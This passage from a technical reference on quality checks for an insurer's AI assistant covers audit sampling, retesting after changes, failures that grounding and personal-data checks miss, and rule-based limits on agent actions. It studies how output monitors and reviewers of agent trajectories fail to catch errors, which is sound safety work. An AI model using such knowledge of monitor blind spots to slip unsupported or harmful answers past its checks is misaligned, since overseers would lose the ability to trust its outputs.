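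The insurer can test its own pair of detectors on labelled answers. If each detector misses 10 of 50 bad answers, and their misses are independent, about two bad answers should get past both. If eight or nine do, the second detector catches too few of the first one's misses to be worth running.

### Auditing released answers

The insurer still needs to read the answers customers received, whatever it calculates from the checks' separate miss rates. It should draw a random sample of released answers, including edited answers, re-asked answers and any released after a timeout. Staff should then label each one against the policy passages the model was given.

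If the true escape rate is *e*, the chance of finding no bad answer in *n* is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For 300 answers, the limit is just under 1%. Handschuh and colleagues give 1.3% for the 300 invoices, which matches a two-sided interval. The limit rises quickly if the sample contains errors:

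| Bad answers found in 300 | Escape rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

If the insurer releases 10,000 answers a day, a 1% limit still allows up to 100 bad ones. Supporting a 0.1% limit takes about 3,000 labelled answers with no errors.

A good service can also fail to produce a clean sample. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of finding no bad answer in 300 is 22%. Drawing new samples until one is clean would make the result meaningless, so the insurer should fix the sample size in advance and report every sample. If reviewers notice only 80% of bad answers, the upper limit that a clean sample puts on the true rate rises to about 1.2%.

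People should do the labelling. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compares GPT-5.4's grades with human grades for answers from a policy assistant for students. The average groundedness scores were almost the same, 1.67 and 1.63 out of 2, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.40, so GPT-5.4 and the human graders often disagreed about individual answers. On correctness, kappa was 0.14, and GPT-5.4 graded more generously than the people did.

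A much larger judge can also be unreliable. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency, whose developers used a model with 744 billion parameters as the judge. A person reviewed 21 of its verdicts and found about 76% of them sound. The judge also took about nine minutes per verdict on the agency's own machine. The developers use its overall scores to guide decisions, but require a person to confirm any single verdict before they edit the source documents. The insurer could likewise use a judge to find suspicious answers for extra review while people label the random sample.

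### Testing again after a change

The escape rate measured in an audit applies only to the version of the service that produced the sample, so it no longer applies after a change of model or prompt. The insurer should record the versions of the model, prompt, policy documents and checks with every answer, and repeat its tests when any of them changes.

The test that uses the least compute sends stored bad answers straight to the checks, without calling the assistant's model. The test set should include the €1,500 answer, Anna Berger's name and account number, a missing deadline, and a simulated timeout for each check. The test should confirm both each check's verdict and what the customer would see. Otherwise it could miss a check that the software runs and records but whose result changes nothing, which Handschuh and colleagues call a "Decorative Check".

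For changes to the assistant itself, Răduță and colleagues recommend two further stages, but they do not measure how well this works. The new version first answers a fixed set of questions with known answers. If it does significantly better than the old version, it handles a small share of live traffic, such as 10%, and the system switches back automatically if quality falls. Their example set has 50 cases. Passing 50 random cases without a failure would show only that the error rate is probably below about 6%, so a set this size is better for catching large regressions than for estimating the escape rate.

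Reliably distinguishing an escape rate of 1% from 2% on live traffic also takes many labels, about 1,800 answers from each version. Running both versions on the same questions and reading only the answers that differ is a more efficient way to find new errors.

The insurer can try a new check or threshold by running it on live answers without letting it block or change them. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls this "detect mode". Staff can then read the answers for which the old and new settings give different results before deciding which to use.

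## Which failures pass even when every check works as designed

A perfect grounding check would still pass an answer taken from last year's policy. Earlier sections gave miss rates for errors that a check should have caught. The checks don't test for the failures below, just as a format check doesn't test whether a valid value is correct. A stricter threshold or a better detector would therefore not reliably stop them.

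The table assumes that each check makes no mistakes on the text it receives.

| Failure | Insurance example | Format | Personal data | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated or wrong document | The answer gives last year's limit of €1,200, but the limit is now €1,500 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Omitted exclusion | "Cameras count as baggage. The baggage limit is €1,200." The policy excludes cameras in checked luggage | Pass | Pass | Pass |
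| Real citation, wrong inference | The answer quotes "We cover sports equipment" to a skier, but the policy's definition of that term excludes skis | Pass | Pass | Pass if the search did not retrieve the definition |
| Correct answer to another question | A customer with a delayed suitcase gets the limit for a lost one | Pass | Pass | Pass, though a relevance check may flag it |
| Harmful advice made of supported sentences | A customer with chest pain reads that treatment needs approval and that the approval line opens at 8 a.m. | Pass | Pass | Pass |
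| Disclosure over several turns | Two harmless totals let a customer work out what the insurer paid someone else | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Wrong action, accurately reported | The assistant cancels an annual policy instead of the cover for one trip, and reports that it has cancelled the annual policy | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The audit in the previous section would miss most of these failures too, because staff label each answer against the passages the model was given. If 1% of released answers are unsupported and another 3% are supported but wrong, the audit would measure an escape rate of 1%. Staff should also compare each sampled answer with the current policy, the customer's question and any action the assistant took.

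### Answers from wrong or outdated documents

Suppose 2% of the insurer's 10,000 daily questions are about the baggage limit, and the search returns last year's policy for half of them. The assistant will give about 100 wrong answers a day, and the grounding check will pass them all until somebody removes the old document.

The remedy is to keep the documents current. Each document needs an owner, a start date and an end date, and the search should skip anything that has expired. Publishing a new policy should remove the old one in the same step. The insurer can then ask the assistant a few questions whose answers have changed and check its replies against figures staff have taken from the new policy.

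*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows that conflicting information can be costly. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the airline's website that said the policy did not apply to requests made after travel.

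Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week of the first booking. The airline refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

Format and personal-data checks would have passed the chatbot's reply. A grounding check could have caught the contradiction if it had compared the reply with the linked page. Whether it would have done so is unknown, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the reply may have come from a fixed script. If the script was wrong, a check that used it as its source would have passed the reply. Comparing the chatbot's source material with the public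 policy page would have revealed the conflict in either case.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website. The tribunal replied that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Other courts need not follow this decision, but an insurer should not assume that a link to the policy excuses a wrong answer above it.

### Evidence from legal research tools

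Law is a demanding test of source quality because court decisions stay in the databases after later courts overrule them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three commercial tools that answer from retrieved legal documents. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not choose the ones that produced the worst answers, and scored every response by hand. Another labeller, using only the written scoring rules, agreed with the original label on 85.4% of a sample of 48 responses (a kappa of 0.77).

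An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly presented a source as support. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The last column shows how many of the hallucinated answers involved an inapplicable source, meaning a real document that does not govern the question, for example because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or because a later court overruled it.

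| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated answers with an inapplicable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 38% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 23% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 34% |

Multiplying the last two columns shows that 6% to 8% of each tool's answers involved an inapplicable source. Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two, but much of the difference came from misreading the documents it retrieved. In several cases, it reported the opposite of what a court had decided. A good grounding check should catch those errors, but it could pass an answer that faithfully repeats an overruled decision. Magesh and colleagues call such an answer "misgrounded" and note that computer scientists might still call it grounded.

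The causes overlap, and the researchers had to infer them by comparing the answers with the lists of retrieved documents. They also chose difficult questions, so the percentages do not estimate how often lawyers see errors in everyday use.

The products have changed since the tests in spring 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study does not cover Lexis's Protégé or Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. The closest to a retest is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 questions to ChatGPT and three smaller legal products. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing which product each came from, and accuracy was between 78% and 81%. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. An insurer that sells different policies in different countries may see a similar drop.

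These results cannot show whether Lexis or Westlaw has improved. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing. Vals AI also let vendors withdraw before publication, which could make the published results look better than those of the market as a whole. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of legal AI research, found that evaluations appear slowly and measure different tasks, so they are hard to compare over time.

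### Real citations that do not support the conclusion

In a trial before the main test, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about abortion law. It applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. As support, it cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes the *Casey* standard and that no court had overturned. A quotation search would pass this citation. An entailment check might also pass the answer, because the case does contain the rule.

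Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors can be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. A lawyer can discover that a case does not exist by searching for its name, but to find the error in the *Casey* answer, the lawyer has to read the cited case and know which later decisions affect it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable, and that exceptions and the ranking of rules make it difficult to find the right authority.

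A grounding check can pass a wrong answer when the search retrieves only part of the relevant text. For example, a skier may ask an insurer's assistant whether a policy covers skis. The policy says "We cover sports equipment", but a definition 20 pages later may exclude skis. If the search retrieves only the first passage, the assistant may wrongly say that skis are covered, and the check can pass that answer because it doesn't have the definition either. The insurer can reduce this risk by storing each benefit with its definitions and exclusions, so that a search always returns them together.

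A checker that looks up sources for itself can also find some of these errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested one on 1,300 excerpts, mostly from real court briefs into which they had inserted errors. Some of the errors changed what a cited case had decided. The checker used GPT-5 with access to legal databases and needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. These are its recall figures for three kinds of error:

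| Error | Recall |
|---|---|
| One or two words changed in a quotation | 95.2% |
| Real case cited for something it does not support | 83.2% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% |

The checker's overall recall was 84.4%, but its F1 score was only 55.0%, which implies a precision of about 41%. Roughly three in five of its alarms were false. It failed in some cases because it could not get the text or page numbers it needed. The insurer owns all its policy documents, so its checker would not have that problem, but false alarms would still take up staff time.

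For decisions with serious consequences, such as rejecting a claim, a person who knows the policy should read the cited clause in context. The reviewer needs the whole document, because the retrieved passage may seem to support the wrong conclusion when read alone.

### Correct answers to a different question

Search software usually ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, and related topics use much of the same vocabulary. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", it relied on a source about moral turpitude, a legal term with an unrelated meaning. The insurer's policy may have separate limits for lost, delayed, damaged and stolen baggage in four similar paragraphs, so a search could return the wrong one.

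When a customer asks about a delayed suitcase, a relevance check should flag an answer about dental treatment, but it may pass one that gives the limit for a lost suitcase. The check also can't detect that a customer has used the wrong word. If someone calls a delayed suitcase "lost", the assistant can answer the question correctly and still give the wrong limit for the situation.

The insurer can test its search separately from the model. Staff write questions, mark the passage that answers each one and run only the search. Retrieval recall is then the share of questions for which the marked passage is among the results. When the search fails, the model may admit that it cannot answer, or it may answer from whatever it received. If those answers are faithful to the wrong passage, then

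share of answers that are grounded but wrong = (1 − retrieval recall) × share of failed searches that the model answers anyway

If retrieval recall is 90% and the model answers after 40% of failed searches, then 4% of questions, or 400 in 10,000, get an answer despite a failed search. In the example at the start of this reference, only 100 unsupported answers got past the grounding check, so improving the search could help more than improving the detector.

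The test questions should include follow-ups such as "And if it turns up later?", which make sense only with the earlier messages. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a 2025 test of multi-turn legal consultations in which the best retrieval recall was only 33%. The models in that test are now old, but a search that receives only the customer's latest message will still lack the information it needs. Many applications therefore have a model rewrite the follow-up as a complete question before searching. The assistant can also name the situation in its answer, for example by starting with "For baggage that arrives late", so the customer can notice a misunderstanding.

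### True sentences that mislead

In the camera example, the policy supports both sentences, but a customer whose camera disappeared from a checked suitcase will conclude that the insurer will pay. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a basic limit of such methods, since a claim can follow logically from its premises and still mislead because readers infer more than the words state. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), which proposes a method for checking claims against evidence, lists half-truths as a separate problem that the method does not solve.

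Splitting an answer into claims does not catch a misleading omission, since each claim is true. Counting how many of the source's facts the answer keeps is not enough either. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examined which facts from news articles survived a discussion between several models, and whether the surviving facts would seriously mislead a reader. Losing a caveat or a piece of counterevidence could make the rest misleading even when much of the information remained. In the insurer's case, dropping five details about how to submit an insurance claim may do less harm than dropping one exclusion.

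The required-facts test described earlier can catch an omission if staff have listed the exclusion for that question. Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks can too, if the insurer has written the exclusion as a rule. This works best for amounts and clear conditions. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that uses a solver to check financial claims against filed company data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92.

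The insurer can prevent some omissions by having software, rather than the model, supply the exclusions. Handschuh and colleagues describe a design called "Model Selects, Rules Write", in which the model chooses a passage and the software displays it word for word. The insurer could attach the relevant exclusions to each passage about a benefit, so that the software always shows them together. The customer would get a longer answer, but the model could not leave out "except in checked luggage".

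A summary can also pass a check of each fact while putting events in the wrong order. For example, a claim summary might correctly say that a customer bought a policy and lost a suitcase but reverse the two events, so that the customer appears to have bought the insurance after the loss. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tested true statements rearranged to create a false story, and concluded that methods that check facts individually are poorly equipped to detect such rearrangements. Its own method also checks the order of events. An insurer could do the same by extracting the dates from a summary and comparing their order with the claim file.

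#### When supported advice is dangerous

The customer with chest pain might receive this answer:

> We pay for hospital treatment abroad if our assistance team approves it first. You can reach the team from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m.

Every sentence in an answer may match the policy exactly, but a customer who reads the answer at midnight may delay getting help. A harmful-content filter would probably pass it because it contains no threats, abuse or dangerous instructions. The danger comes from the customer's condition and the time of day, and the grounding check does not assess what the customer is likely to do next.

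Medical emergencies should bypass the ordinary answering process. If a message mentions symptoms, an injury or immediate danger, the application can show a fixed, staff-approved text that starts with the local emergency number, and connect the customer to a person. A search for a few key words will miss some emergencies, so the insurer should test this step on real messages and accept more false alarms than it would elsewhere.

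For less urgent subjects, experienced staff should regularly read whole conversations and ask what a customer would do after reading each answer. Software can help by pointing out omissions and unsupported claims while leaving the judgment to the reviewer, as in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026). Reviewers who see only a list of approved sentences would be unlikely to notice that the advice as a whole is dangerous.

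### Disclosures spread over several answers

A job and a city can identify someone without a name, as with the cellist in an earlier section. Totals can also reveal information about a person to a customer who isn't looking for it.

Suppose a choir has a group insurance policy, and one member asks the assistant how the claims from its last tour are progressing. The assistant first answers that two members have claimed, and later that the insurer has paid €1,900 in total. The member who asked received €1,200, so can work out that the other claimant received €700, and can probably identify that person because everyone in the choir remembers who else lost a suitcase.

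Checking the whole conversation at once would find a name split between two messages, but neither of these answers contains a name or an account number. The remedy, as with the cellist, is to keep other customers' records from the assistant. The insurer should enforce this limit in the database itself, so that a search returns only the logged-in customer's own claims. Access limits also protect the data if someone deliberately gets around the output checks.

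### Wrong actions, accurately reported

An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to change a policy or make a payment. In the last row of the table, the customer asked the assistant to cancel the cover for a June trip, and it cancelled the annual policy instead. Its message, "I have cancelled your annual policy", is true and matches the database record, but the customer is already uninsured when a check runs on it.

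To find the mistake, a checker needs the agent's trajectory, which is the record of the customer's request, the agent's plan, every tool call and every result. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested how well 14 models can find errors in such records. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, takes real trajectories in English and Chinese and inserts three kinds of error:

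- In a planning error, the agent invents a premise and acts on it. It might assume that the customer has only one policy.
- In a tool-use error, the agent calls a tool that does not exist or gives a tool the wrong inputs, such as the number of the annual policy.
- In a perception error, the agent misreads or leaves out part of a tool's result. It might overlook a note that a cancellation is permanent.

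The researchers focused on subtle errors because an agent can carry on after an error that passes format validation. The models had to decide whether a trajectory contained an error and, if so, identify the first wrong step. They could also answer "uncertain", which earned half a point.

| Measure | Best result, English | Best result, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether there is an error | 72.4% | 64.6% |
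| Identifying the first wrong step | 76.2% | 68.1% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the first measure. In Chinese, the 13 models behind the leader scored between 46% and 55%, so they did little better than guessing. The second measure uses only trajectories that contain an error, so scores on it can be higher than on the first. The model that was best at locating errors in Chinese scored only 46% at deciding whether a trajectory contained one.

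Models released since then may do better, and artificial errors may differ from natural ones. However, Qiu and colleagues found that models that scored well on HaluCheck also tended to detect natural errors well. A model trained on their examples performed worse on agent errors from another collection. An insurer should therefore not rely on a model that reviews trajectories as its only protection against wrong actions.

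Knowing where an error began is useful even after it has caused harm. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested chains in which up to three models revised an answer in turn. Over 500 runs, the average hallucination score in the three-model chains fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. A check on the final text would have recorded the lower hallucination score but could not have shown which model introduced a remaining error. The insurer should store every step so that staff can trace a wrong cancellation to the plan, the tool call or a misread result.

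#### Limiting what the agent can do

The most reliable protection comes before the action. In a design that Handschuh and colleagues call "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", the model can only propose an action. Rules in ordinary software then admit the proposal, refuse it with a reason or narrow it. The insurer's rules might produce these decisions:

| Proposed action | Decision |
|---|---|
| Look up the customer's own claim | Admit |
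| Pay €1,500 for a lost suitcase | Narrow the payment to the €1,200 limit and send it to staff for approval |
| Change another customer's address | Refuse |
| Cancel an annual policy | Narrow to a draft until the customer confirms the policy's name and end date |

The last rule is necessary because the customer is allowed to cancel the annual policy. The software can verify that permission, but not whether the customer meant something else. The confirmation should therefore come from the database and state the consequence: "This ends your cover for all trips from today." A confirmation written by the model could repeat the model's mistake and refer only to the June trip.

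Limits on amounts also put a ceiling on the damage. If the agent can make payments of up to €200 without approval, and no more than 50 a day, the most it can wrongly pay out in a day is

50 × €200 = €10,000

This figure holds however badly the model or its checks perform, as long as the payment system enforces both limits. Larger payments and irreversible actions should go to a member of staff. That person needs to see the customer's original request beside the proposed action, because the agent's summary may accurately describe the wrong action.
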